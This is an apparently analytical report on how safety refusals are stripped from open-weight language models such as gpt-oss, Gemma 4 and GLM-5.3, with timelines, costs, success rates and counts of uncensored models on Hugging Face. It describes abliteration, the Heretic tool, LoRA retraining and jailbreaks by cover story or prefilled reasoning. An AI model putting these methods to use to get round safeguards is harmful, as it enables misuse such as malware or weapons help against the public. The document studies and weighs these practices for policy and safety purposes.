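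The date for the 120B model is much less certain. *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of gpt-oss-120b-heretic by kldzj*, a page of compressed copies, shows a default prompt dated 17 November 2025, so an edited 120B existed by then. huihui-ai's Ollama page, *gpt-oss-abliterated*, offers both 20B and 120B versions and seems to have last changed around October. The first edited 120B could be considerably older than either page suggests. The 104 days between release and 17 November are therefore only an upper limit on the lag, not evidence that the larger model's safety behavior lasted three months.

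### Morris's "base" version

Less than two weeks after the release, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, an attempt to undo all of OpenAI's post-training (VentureBeat, 2025). The model continued whatever text it received and no longer worked through a problem before answering.

Morris reasoned that the model retained most of what it had learned in pretraining, so a small correction might restore its old behavior. He used ordinary web text to train a LoRA adapter with about 0.3% as many parameters as the model. The text was meant to get the model used to continuing documents again, not to teach it anything new.

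Training took four days on eight H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2,300, far more than Lermen and colleagues spent to retrain a model more than three times as large. Recovering a base model's general behavior takes more training than stopping a chat model from refusing.

The resulting model would write material that the official model refuses to write, such as instructions for building a weapon. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. But OpenAI's training still had some effect. If a user formatted the prompt as a conversation with an assistant, the model sometimes responded like a polite chatbot again. It could also still reason in OpenAI's original format, but less well.

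Some readers thought Morris had claimed to recover OpenAI's unpublished base model. He clarified that he had recovered only its "distribution with some error", not its weights. He meant that his model assigns roughly the same probabilities to the next piece of text as the real base model would, even if its parameters differ. Only OpenAI can measure the error, because nobody else has the original model.

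It is debatable whether Morris's version counts as a refusal-free variant, because he wanted a model that behaves like a base model and the lack of refusals was a side effect. His version also gave other people a rough substitute for the base model that OpenAI had withheld. Someone could train it on filtered conversations, as Hartford did with Llama.

### Obstacles in the design of gpt-oss

OpenAI did not design gpt-oss to resist editing, but three of its features got in the way of the usual tools.

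The most unusual feature of gpt-oss was the format of its weights. OpenAI post-trained the models with most of their parameters in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, and published them that way. Each of these parameters takes 4 bits, and every group of 32 shares an 8-bit scale, so the average is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per parameter. Tools for editing weights normally work with 16-bit parameters. Converting the files to 16 bits doesn't add any precision, but it lets the tools edit them.

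| Model | As published | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 GB | 42 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 234 GB |

Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, had already published a 16-bit copy of the 20B model, and huihui-ai started from that copy. At 16 bits, the 120B model needs at least three 80 GB GPUs. That is more than most hobbyists have, but the model fits easily on the kind of eight-GPU server that was too small for Llama 3.1 405B.

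Converting an edited model back to 4 bits can also undo part of the edit. Before scaling, MXFP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If an edit changes a parameter from 3 to 3.3, rounding returns it to 3. Featherless' *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-mxfp4-abliterated-v2* (2025) describes how huihui-ai later simulated the rounding during training so that the model learned changes large enough to survive it.

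Both models are also mixtures of experts, like Mixtral, but with many more experts. Each layer has 32 experts in the 20B and 128 in the 120B, and the router picks four for every token. An editor has to stop every expert from adding to the refusal direction, which means editing 768 experts (24 layers × 32) in the smaller model and 4,608 (36 layers × 128) in the larger. This is quick if the software supports the design. Software for training such models was less dependable. Morris told VentureBeat that the Hugging Face tools crashed often and that he had to write his own program to work around them.

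The third feature was the reasoning. Roe and colleagues noticed that in nearly all of the 20B model's refusals, the reasoning restated the request, classed it as disallowed, often by reference to the model's "policy", and concluded that the model must refuse. In one case the reasoning concluded that an answer was allowed and planned a reply, but the model refused anyway. An edit that changed only the reasoning or only the final answer could therefore leave some refusals in place.

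None of this delayed uncensored versions of gpt-oss-20b by more than a day or two. In 2023, Mixtral's first uncensored version had been delayed because the software wasn't ready. By August 2025, volunteers could rely on a company to convert the weights and on editing code they had already used on other reasoning models.

### Quality and revisions

On its Ollama page, huihui-ai calls the edited gpt-oss a crude proof of concept, but this was the account's standard description, so readers can learn little from it about this particular model.

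In September, huihui-ai revised its abliterated gpt-oss-20b. *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated-v2* describes the second version as a fine-tuned copy of the first, so huihui-ai evidently thought that editing alone had left room for improvement. Featherless dates the 4-bit copy of the second version to 27 September. According to Hugging Face, huihui-ai also updated the first version's repository that day, so its files may differ from those people downloaded in August. The notes to the second version report how smoothly the training went, but not how often the model refuses or how well it does on ordinary benchmarks.

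The best measurement of a public gpt-oss variant comes from Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*. They released versions of ten open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b, that were meant to answer every request. On 100 harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b's refusal rate fell from 99% to 2%, as judged by another language model. They reported only minor losses in instruction following, science and math.

Zhao and Dong tested their own models, so their results are not independent evidence. The usual software couldn't run the 16-bit gpt-oss, so they had their version answer each question once instead of four times, which makes its ability scores less reliable. Their claim to have made the first open-weight model of this kind is hard to accept, since Luna and Sung's model came two years earlier. But the drop from 99 refusals to 2 is too large for these problems to explain. They attribute the drop to "a relatively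 simple recipe", which they don't describe.

Their collection also includes a version of DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 update of the full 671B R1 model, that refused none of the 100 requests. It is the earliest full-size R1 on record with its refusals of harmful requests removed, which happened within about three months of the update's release.

According to an uploader's figures in *gpt-oss-120b-heretic-mxfp4-q8-hi-mlx*, an automated tool cut the 120B model's refusals from 97 to 19 in one later version and 22 in another, presumably out of 100. If those figures are right, some public versions still refused about a fifth of harmful requests. OpenAI's own private version is better evidence that someone can remove nearly all of the model's refusals without damaging it.

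Editing a model can't add knowledge it never had. When Roe and colleagues got the 20B model to write sexual content, the text often turned into nonsense, and they suspected OpenAI's data filtering was the cause. An edited copy would presumably have the same weakness. In biology, however, filtering had no visible effect. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, which had trained on the full biology datasets, and it scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology tests.

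### Whether OpenAI's approach worked on its own terms

OpenAI's case for the release depended on the model being too weak to cause severe harm even without its refusals. The edit by huihui-ai confirmed the company's assumption that the refusals could be removed, but did not undermine its conclusion about harm. A volunteer with an editing script is also far less capable than the attacker in the study.

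The study's conclusion is harder to check. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed one comparison with an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but said the process did not change its conclusions.

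METR considered six of its recommendations urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them. The sixth was to explain exactly what would qualify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't say what they were, so outsiders can't tell how far below High the altered model was.

The altered gpt-oss may not have been far from OpenAI's High level in biology. It came close to o3, which had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. Both models fell short of the experts' 54% on the fourth, which involves finding errors in published lab procedures. In July, OpenAI had started treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests, but put the chance that gpt-oss-120b would look High in hindsight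 at about 25%. Greenblatt still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance.

OpenAI's other claim, that gpt-oss added little to existing open-weight models, is better supported in one respect. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss special training and web access but tested its main open-weight rivals largely as they were, which should have exaggerated its lead. But their comparison did not account for cost or, as they acknowledged, ease of use. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80 GB GPU. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI's models were much cheaper and easier to run than Kimi K2, though he wasn't sure how much that mattered for misuse.

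thezvi had a broader objection to judging a release by what is already available. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes the test while the total danger keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues raised the same problem and recommended considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so by requiring the model to stay below High, which is a real limit only if the threshold is sound and stays where it is.

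The study was still a clear improvement on what other developers had done. OpenAI tested the kind of model that people would have a few days after the release. Steven Adler, who has often criticized OpenAI's safety testing, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which suggestions it had rejected.

The refusals mainly protected businesses and ordinary users who kept the official version, and some of those users found them irritating. One complained that gpt-oss wouldn't acknowledge recognizing the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise". OpenAI accepted that irritation for a safeguard it knew others could remove, which is reasonable if most people never download an edited copy.

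The study also considered only attackers who start from OpenAI's weights. METR noted that it left out cases where, for example, a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishes the resulting model. An attacker could start from that model, with much of the expensive work already done.

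## Automated removal and the releases of late 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, models altered with a program called Heretic began to appear on Hugging Face. Heretic automates abliteration, so people could now remove a model's refusals without knowing much about how it works inside. Over the next four and a half months, people published new uncensored models at nearly four times the earlier rate. The time between a model's release and the appearance of an altered copy had less room to shrink, because practiced volunteers already needed only a day or two for a popular model. By August 2026, an altered copy of a 753-billion-parameter model also took roughly a day or two to appear.

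### What Heretic automated

Editing out refusals had always involved trial and error. A light edit leaves some refusals in place and a heavy one can damage the model, so volunteers had to search for a balance by hand.

Heretic, written by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automates that search. It tries many versions of the edit and scores each one on how often the model still refuses and how far its predictions on harmless requests have moved from the original's. The user gets a version that does well on both. The second score can miss the small loss of truthfulness that editing causes, so an automatic search won't necessarily avoid it.

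10a Labs slightly overstates the change when it says that removing refusals took a working knowledge of a model's internals before November 2025, and that Heretic reduced the job to a single command. The forum post *What does abliteration actually cost* recounts that failspy had already packaged the method into a software library, and that Hugging Face had hosted a tutorial since June 2024. But users of the library or tutorial still had to run and adapt code, and judge for themselves whether an edit had worked.

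Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's safety behavior used to require a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it (WYSU, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). But a laptop at that price would only handle a very small model.

### Production before and after November 2025

10a Labs counted the original uncensored models on Hugging Face, excluding compressed copies and merges. It found no models made with Heretic from October 2025 and 132 from November, which was 55.5% of that month's originals. The average number of originals rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before Heretic to about 338 a month in the 4.5 months after.

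Heretic probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Its share of new originals in the first quarter of 2026 was 54%. If its share was similar throughout, people were making about 155 models a month by other means, compared with the old average of 89. Some of those may be unlabeled Heretic models, since 10a Labs couldn't identify the technique behind a fifth of all originals. The old average is also low because it includes the first months of 2024, before volunteers had the editing method. In November 2025, people made about 106 models with other or unlabeled methods.

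The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. The larger figure counts everyone who published an original at any point since January 2024, so they were not necessarily all active at once. About 415 producers joined in 4.5 months, or 92 a month, compared with 29 a month before.

The newcomers were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% of Heretic users published only one, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning. One account, MuXodious, modified models from 72 families in 79 days.

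In 2025, some models, like Qwen3 32B, had been out for weeks before one of a handful of volunteers removed their safety behavior. With hundreds more people able to do this, a model is less likely to be overlooked for long. The tool should therefore have shortened the longest delays more than the shortest ones, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Counts of labels show the same growth. NPR found over 6,000 models labeled "abliterated" on Hugging Face in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (Guézennec, 2026) reports 8,159 by 23 September 2026. These totals overstate the number of separate models because compressed copies usually keep the label.

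### Ten minutes for Llama 3.3 and 90 minutes for Gemma 4

In May 2026, the *Financial Times* used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. Its article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reports that this took less than 10 minutes "without any specialist hardware". The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused.

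The *Financial Times* obtained this result itself, but it published neither a refusal rate nor a test of whether the model had lost any ability. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary gaming card even at 4 bits each, so the newspaper either counted more powerful hardware as unspecialized or used a smaller version of the model.

The *Financial Times* test was new in showing that journalists could remove Llama 3.3's safety training. The ten minutes it took were processing time and don't indicate how long the safety training lasted after release. The model had been out for about 17 months by then, and huihui-ai had published an edited copy within five days of its release. Ten minutes is also not especially fast, since Palisade had reported one minute for the 8B Llama 3 in 2024, using fine-tuning.

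Weidmann told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family of 2026, within 90 minutes of its release. This figure is closer to a lag because it is measured from the release. It isn't quite one, since he didn't say which size of model he modified or claim to have published the result in that time. He is also the only source for the claim, and he has an interest in his tool looking fast.

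Even so, 90 minutes is believable. Volunteers had edited Qwen models on the day of release or the day after in 2024 and 2025, and a small model takes minutes to process once the software supports it. The upload time of his files would be better evidence than his recollection.

Weidmann also said people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models. Going by the 10a Labs figures, there were only about 800 originals by early March, so either production rose sharply in the spring or his total includes models 10a Labs would have left out.

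A fast edit doesn't necessarily remove all of a model's safety behavior. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares twelve altered versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on 400 harmful requests, with a language model judging the answers. The most compliant version scored 89.8%, failing on about 40 requests.

Google told the *Financial Times* that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models internally before launch. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, said it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code with educational value, even if someone could use it to develop malware. Meta declined to comment.

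### GLM-5.3 and the other large releases of 2026

| Model | Time | What the figure measures | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Under 10 minutes | Processing time, 17 months after release | The *Financial Times*, which ran the tool |
| Gemma 4 | Within 90 minutes | Release to a finished edit | Heretic's author |
| GLM-5.3 | About 1 day | Release of the weights to an altered copy | The copy's maker |
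| GLM-5.3 | About 3 days | Release of the weights to a paid service | The company selling it |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Perhaps 6 days | Release to a paid service | The company selling it; the release date is a guess |

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, at first only through its own services. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with security partners because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly delayed open weights on safety grounds, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). In the same article, Z.ai said it had screened risky requests,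 monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training stays with the weights when somebody else runs them.

The weights came out around 28 August. An altered copy by the Hugging Face account dealignai (2026) is dated 29 August. That date comes from the maker's own "updated" label, which is weaker evidence than a commit date, but Anthropic also reported that modified versions were online within days.

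Z.ai's earlier releases help explain the speed. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, so anyone who had worked on the older model already had suitable software and knew what hardware to rent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 and found signs that it resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who host such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

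The first altered copy with a known date appeared 15 days after the August launch. Z.ai held back the weights for the first 14 days, and the model's refusals delayed the copy by about one more.

GLM-5.3 could do much more damage than the models volunteers had altered before. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, had released only to trusted defenders. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed results. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. CAISI, which counts partial successes and the best of three tries, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best US models but called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far.

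Kimi K3, which appeared in July, is far larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But when the US and UK safety institutes tested it on 41 tasks like these, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged 20. The danger of an altered model evidently depends a good deal on what its developer trained it to do, and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 heavily on security work.

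Kimi K3 would be a harder test of whether a model's size delays the removal of its refusals. At 16 bits, its parameters would take up 5.6 TB, enough to fill nine standard eight-GPU servers. It is unknown how long refusals lasted in Kimi K3 or in Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026.

### The cost of removal at 753 billion parameters

Anthropic also removed GLM-5.3's refusals itself, which gives the best available measurement for a model of nearly a trillion parameters. By Vonk's account, the work took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. The edited model refused 2–12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and its performance on science questions did not drop. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

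Both figures are surprisingly high. Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a 70B model would cost under $5. GLM-5.3 is about 11 times that size, but even the lower estimate is at least 240 times the price, so size alone can't explain the difference. The higher figure presumably includes failed attempts, and a careful edit of a reasoning model may need far more testing than the simple edits of 2024. Someone willing to accept a rougher result could probably spend less.

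The cost is still too low to be much of an obstacle. At 16 bits, the model needs about 1.5 TB of memory, or three eight-GPU servers. A practiced team using all 24 GPUs would need 25 hours to complete 600 GPU-hours of work, at about $48 an hour. That is consistent with an altered copy appearing a day after the weights. The hardware may have determined the delay in this case, but it did not explain the three-week wait for Llama 3.1 405B.

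Editing GLM-5.3's weights made misuse more reliable, but attackers could often get past its safeguards without doing so. Anthropic's researchers tried three methods of getting the model to carry out attacks in a simulated world, with 50 attempts for each variant. A cover story worked 64% of the time, and writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. The edited model complied every time.

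Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk thinks this is compatible with Z.ai's account of two weeks of hardening, since whatever Z.ai added turned out to be removable. He also points out that Anthropic's warning is commercially convenient, because Anthropic keeps its own weights private and GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival. That is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the cost estimate, but a weaker reason to doubt that removal works, since people with the opposite interests have shown many times that it does.

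### Selling access to altered models

On 31 August 2026, three days after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, a Palo Alto startup named Abliteration began selling access to a version with the refusals edited out. Wright (2026) reported the launch for Gizmodo in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company runs the model on its own servers and doesn't offer the altered weights for download, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Strictly speaking, it hasn't published a refusal-free variant, but customers can still use one without needing three servers to run it.

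Abliteration told Gizmodo that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers business customers tools to set their own rules and lists security testers, trust-and-safety teams and defense contractors among the intended users. But the company also advertises that it keeps no record of requests by default, which makes abuse harder to notice.

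Venice.ai sold such access before Abliteration did. 10a Labs found that by early 2026 it offered several uncensored models alongside mainstream ones, at prices from $0.20 per million input tokens. One of the uncensored models was a small GLM model that someone had altered with Heretic. The model Abliteration sold in August was more capable than the uncensored models sold before it.

On 23 October, Abliteration added a cheaper service built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*. The company gave the original model's full name as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. If the last four digits are its release date, Abliteration's service followed six days later. Wright also cites TechCrunch's finding that Abliteration's AI had agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

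Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the August launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a gray market of companies selling the same models with their safeguards broken. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was alarmed that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. At the time, the federal government had only a voluntary scheme for checking new models before release, which exempted open-source models.

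McGuire's complaint is easier to act on than most complaints about open weights, because a government can regulate a company with an office and paying customers, unlike a file that thousands of people have copied. Regulating the company would not affect people who run the model themselves, but fewer people do that with a model this size.

### Weidmann's case for unrestricted models

Weidmann told NPR that AI is an information system much like a search engine, and that criminals use it just as they use other tools. He objected to "this very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, which he thought created a stifling intellectual climate. His larger worry was that existing power structures would become permanent if only powerful people had unrestricted models. He said he was working to keep Heretic available even if sites like Hugging Face take down altered models.

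Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the US counterterrorism research center NCITE, told NPR that he was less worried about the information altered models provide than about their encouragement. Unlike a search engine, some of these models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, and Hunter feared the effect on somebody with no other social contact.

The comparison also fits GLM-5.3 poorly, because that model can do the work, not just describe it. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a smaller model from the same family as GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Vonk puts the cost at $20.40.

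Weidmann's argument about power is harder to dismiss, and the events of 2026 partly support it. Developers of the strongest US models for cyber work gave access only to users they had vetted, and Vonk, who favors running models at home, observes that whoever decides who gets access has a lot of control. But people who want independence from a handful of companies can get most of it from an ordinary open-weight model. Removing the model's refusals further helps those whose work they obstruct. Schwartz, though worried about Heretic, accepts that uncensored models are useful for security research and catching criminals, and Hunter mentions police simulating terrorist attacks. In training courses, Guézennec asks Claude and an uncensored model the same question to show what alignment is.

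There was still little evidence of harm in the autumn of 2026. NPR described a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. Lambert's point counts against predictions of immediate disaster but is weaker evidence about the longer term, because five or six weeks is a short time to discover an attack and trace it to a particular model, especially when the developer has no records of the model's use.

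## How widely the modified models spread

Three studies counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face. Their totals ranged from about 3,500 to 12,000, mainly because they counted different things. Most of the repositories hold compressed copies of somebody else's model, and three accounts made over half of those copies. By September 2025 the models had been downloaded tens of millions of times, but nobody knows by how many people.

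### Three counts and their definitions

| Study | Period | What counts as uncensored | Total | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To 1 July 2025 | Any text model without proper safeguards | 11,598 models | 8,647, included |
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | Repositories that match words such as "uncensored" | 8,608 repositories | At least 4,609, included |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Models that somebody altered on purpose to remove safety behavior | 3,471 originals | 8,164, counted separately |

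The definition in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is the broadest. Lin and colleagues linked 17,104 candidate models to their parent models and training data, then trained a neural network to classify them using those links and the models' descriptions. This method can identify a model with an innocent description if, for example, its maker trained it on a dataset known to be toxic. It also includes models that nobody altered, such as the most downloaded entry, the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no safeguards to remove. Perplexity's R1 1776 is included too, although its makers were interested in Chinese politics, not harmful requests.

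Sokhansanj searched repository names, tags and descriptions for about 20 terms, including "roleplay", so the search probably picked up some models whose makers cared more about fiction than about removing refusals. 10a Labs used the narrowest definition and had an AI classifier separate originals from copies, but its count leaves out models released before 2024, including the first uncensored versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

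The studies give similar estimates once compressed copies and merges are removed from Lin's figure, which leaves roughly 2,200 models by July 2025. The monthly rate that 10a Labs reports implies that people published about 1,960 originals between January 2024 and October 2025. The two figures cover different periods and slightly different kinds of model, but both suggest that there were around 2,000 separate uncensored models in the second half of 2025. The 10a Labs count then rose to 3,471 by early March 2026, after Heretic had sped up production.

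Even the larger counts of modified models are a tiny share of Hugging Face. The 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted were about 0.4% of the more than two million on the site at the time. Most held small models, and the most common size was about 8 billion parameters, which can run on a gaming graphics card.

### When the growth began

Sokhansanj links the first acceleration in uncensored models to the release of "Qwen2 and Llama 2 in June–July 2023". The date is right for Llama 2, but Alibaba released Qwen2 on 7 June 2024. Lin and colleagues date even the original Qwen 7B to August 2023. The simplest explanation is that Sokhansanj gave the wrong year for Qwen2.

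Qwen had no part in the 2023 growth, despite what the dating error suggests. Llama 2 didn't start that growth either. In Lin's data, the number of new uncensored models per month began rising in April 2023, three months before Llama 2's release and around the time volunteers began filtering refusals out of chat data. It rose from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025. Qwen2's correct date fits the steepest growth in Sokhansanj's chart, which came in the second half of 2024. By then volunteers also had the editing method.

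Sokhansanj noticed that growth had slowed by August 2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable base models. The slowdown had ended by early 2026, when 10a Labs counted between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month.

### Why downloads are not users

The thousands of uncensored model repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 repositories with no available figure. That is only about 12% more than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular standard model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

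Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which works out to about 179 million in total, four times Sokhansanj's total. Their broad definition explains much of the gap. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are unaltered and have nothing to do with people removing refusals. Three are from Mistral, and four are older models from the research group EleutherAI. Together they account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total.

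According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small configuration file that comes with the model. Neither figure is therefore a number of people. Someone who loads the same model onto a new rented server each day adds a download each time. Compressed models in the common GGUF format can inflate the figure further, because a repository often offers the same model at several compression levels and the site counts each file separately. Copying the whole repository may add a dozen downloads at once.

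Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* confirms that the totals are "not deduplicated by user". An organization can pay for anonymized request logs for its own models, which would allow a better estimate, but outside researchers can't get the logs for models that others publish.

Download counts can also understate use. They leave out copies that people get from Ollama or another host, and they treat a company that serves a model to thousands of customers as a single download. Lin and colleagues confirmed 52 websites running uncensored models, counting only those whose underlying models they could identify. Sokhansanj later considered hosted use rare, having found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025, but that overlooks smaller services like these.

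The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more useful than either total because Hugging Face counts both the same way. It suggests that there was some interest in uncensored models, but much less than in ordinary ones.

Sokhansanj's conclusion that users prefer full-precision models is doubtful. It is based on the study's finding that compressed models made up almost half of the repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. Yet the account mradermacher, which mainly publishes compressed copies, received 21.5% of all downloads. Sokhansanj inferred precision from labels and treated unlabeled repositories as full precision, so the study probably misclassified many compressed copies.

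### How often the altered models comply

In Sokhansanj's test, 20 altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average. The comparison figure of 19.2% comes from only five unaltered models. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the altered models, a figure from an earlier draft.)

The gap is too large to be chance, but neither average is precise. One of the five unaltered models, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. The two groups also aren't matched. For example, the altered models included derivatives of Falcon and GLM, but the test had no unaltered version of either. Sokhansanj favored large and recent models within each family, so the 20 aren't a random sample of the 8,608.

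The choice of requests matters more, because some are unsafe only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A model that wrote the poem was counted as complying with an unsafe request, so the 19.2% figure overstates how often ordinary models help with something most people would consider harmful. For plainly harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack on elderly people, compliance rose from about zero to more than 75%.

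GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades for whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of 300 cases.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on 84 of the models they had classified as uncensored and 22 with safeguards, using 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models answered 69.3% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23.1% for the models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware but only 40% of those for adult content. Lin and colleagues describe all 84 as confirmed uncensored, although on average these models still refused almost a third of the requests. Judging by both tests, a typical public variant answers perhaps 70–80% of harmful requests, noticeably fewer than the best models that research teams made privately do.

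### From the maker to the application

Hartford's team made the 8B version of Dolphin 2.9 from Llama 3, and another account, QuantFactory, published a compressed copy. Lin and colleagues traced that copy to Muah.AI, a subscription service for erotic role-play with over 14,000 active users and memberships that started at $19.99 a month. The service called the model "LLMv2 (NSFW)", and Lin's team identified it only from users' posts on the company's Discord server. Muah.AI's customers could use an altered Llama without knowing it, and most of them would not be counted in Hugging Face's download figures.

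A modified model needs fewer resources to run after compression, but compression doesn't bring back its refusals. In Lin's tests, compressed copies answered 68.1% of harmful requests, compared with 71.9% for the models they came from, a small difference for a sample of this size.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but huihui-ai's models average more than nine and everyone else's fewer than two. Many obscure models were presumably never worth copying.

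Making the models and copying them are largely separate activities. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 accounts that published compressed copies, about as many as made originals, but only 24% of the makers also did any copying. Of the makers, 61% published a single model. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of all the compressed copies:

| Account | Compressed copies | Share | How it chooses models |
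|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | Takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | Looks for words linked to uncensoring |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | Converts models of every kind, over 26,000 in all |

These accounts don't need to be interested in removing safeguards. RichardErkhov converts almost every model, including uncensored ones, and mradermacher mostly makes the copies people request.

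Downloads are concentrated too. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts received 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. The study's abstract gives the first figure as the share for the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, but the main text shows that it is for the top five.

10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 projects that use or recommend an uncensored model. The Dolphin family appears in 499 of them, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, which offers Dolphin by default and lets a developer add it with one command. The documentation of 43% of the projects mentions Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and the rise began before Heretic existed. Convenience seems to have mattered more to developers than the number of models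 available.

Most of the Dolphin models described so far started from base weights, so much of the use that 10a Labs recorded involves models that never had their original developer's safety training.

The projects are mostly obscure, averaging about seven stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) each. General chatbots make up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. 10a Labs classed 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious. Lin's team had reviewed 229 such projects by hand and found only 14, or 6%, designed for malicious services, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. The projects changed between the two studies, but differing definitions of "malicious" and 10a Labs' reliance on an unchecked AI classifier probably each explain a good part of the gap, so the true share of harmful projects remains uncertain.

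### What Hugging Face prohibits

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes the company's ban on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" and says the company can remove content and suspend accounts. The ban is easy to apply to a file that contains a virus. *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company disabled five models that concealed malware. A general chat model without refusals is harder to judge, because it may write malware for one user and a murder mystery for another.

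Lin and colleagues take the strict view that uploading uncensored models violates the policy. They add that Hugging Face steps in only after a user complains. A complaint opens a public discussion that the model's maker can see, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

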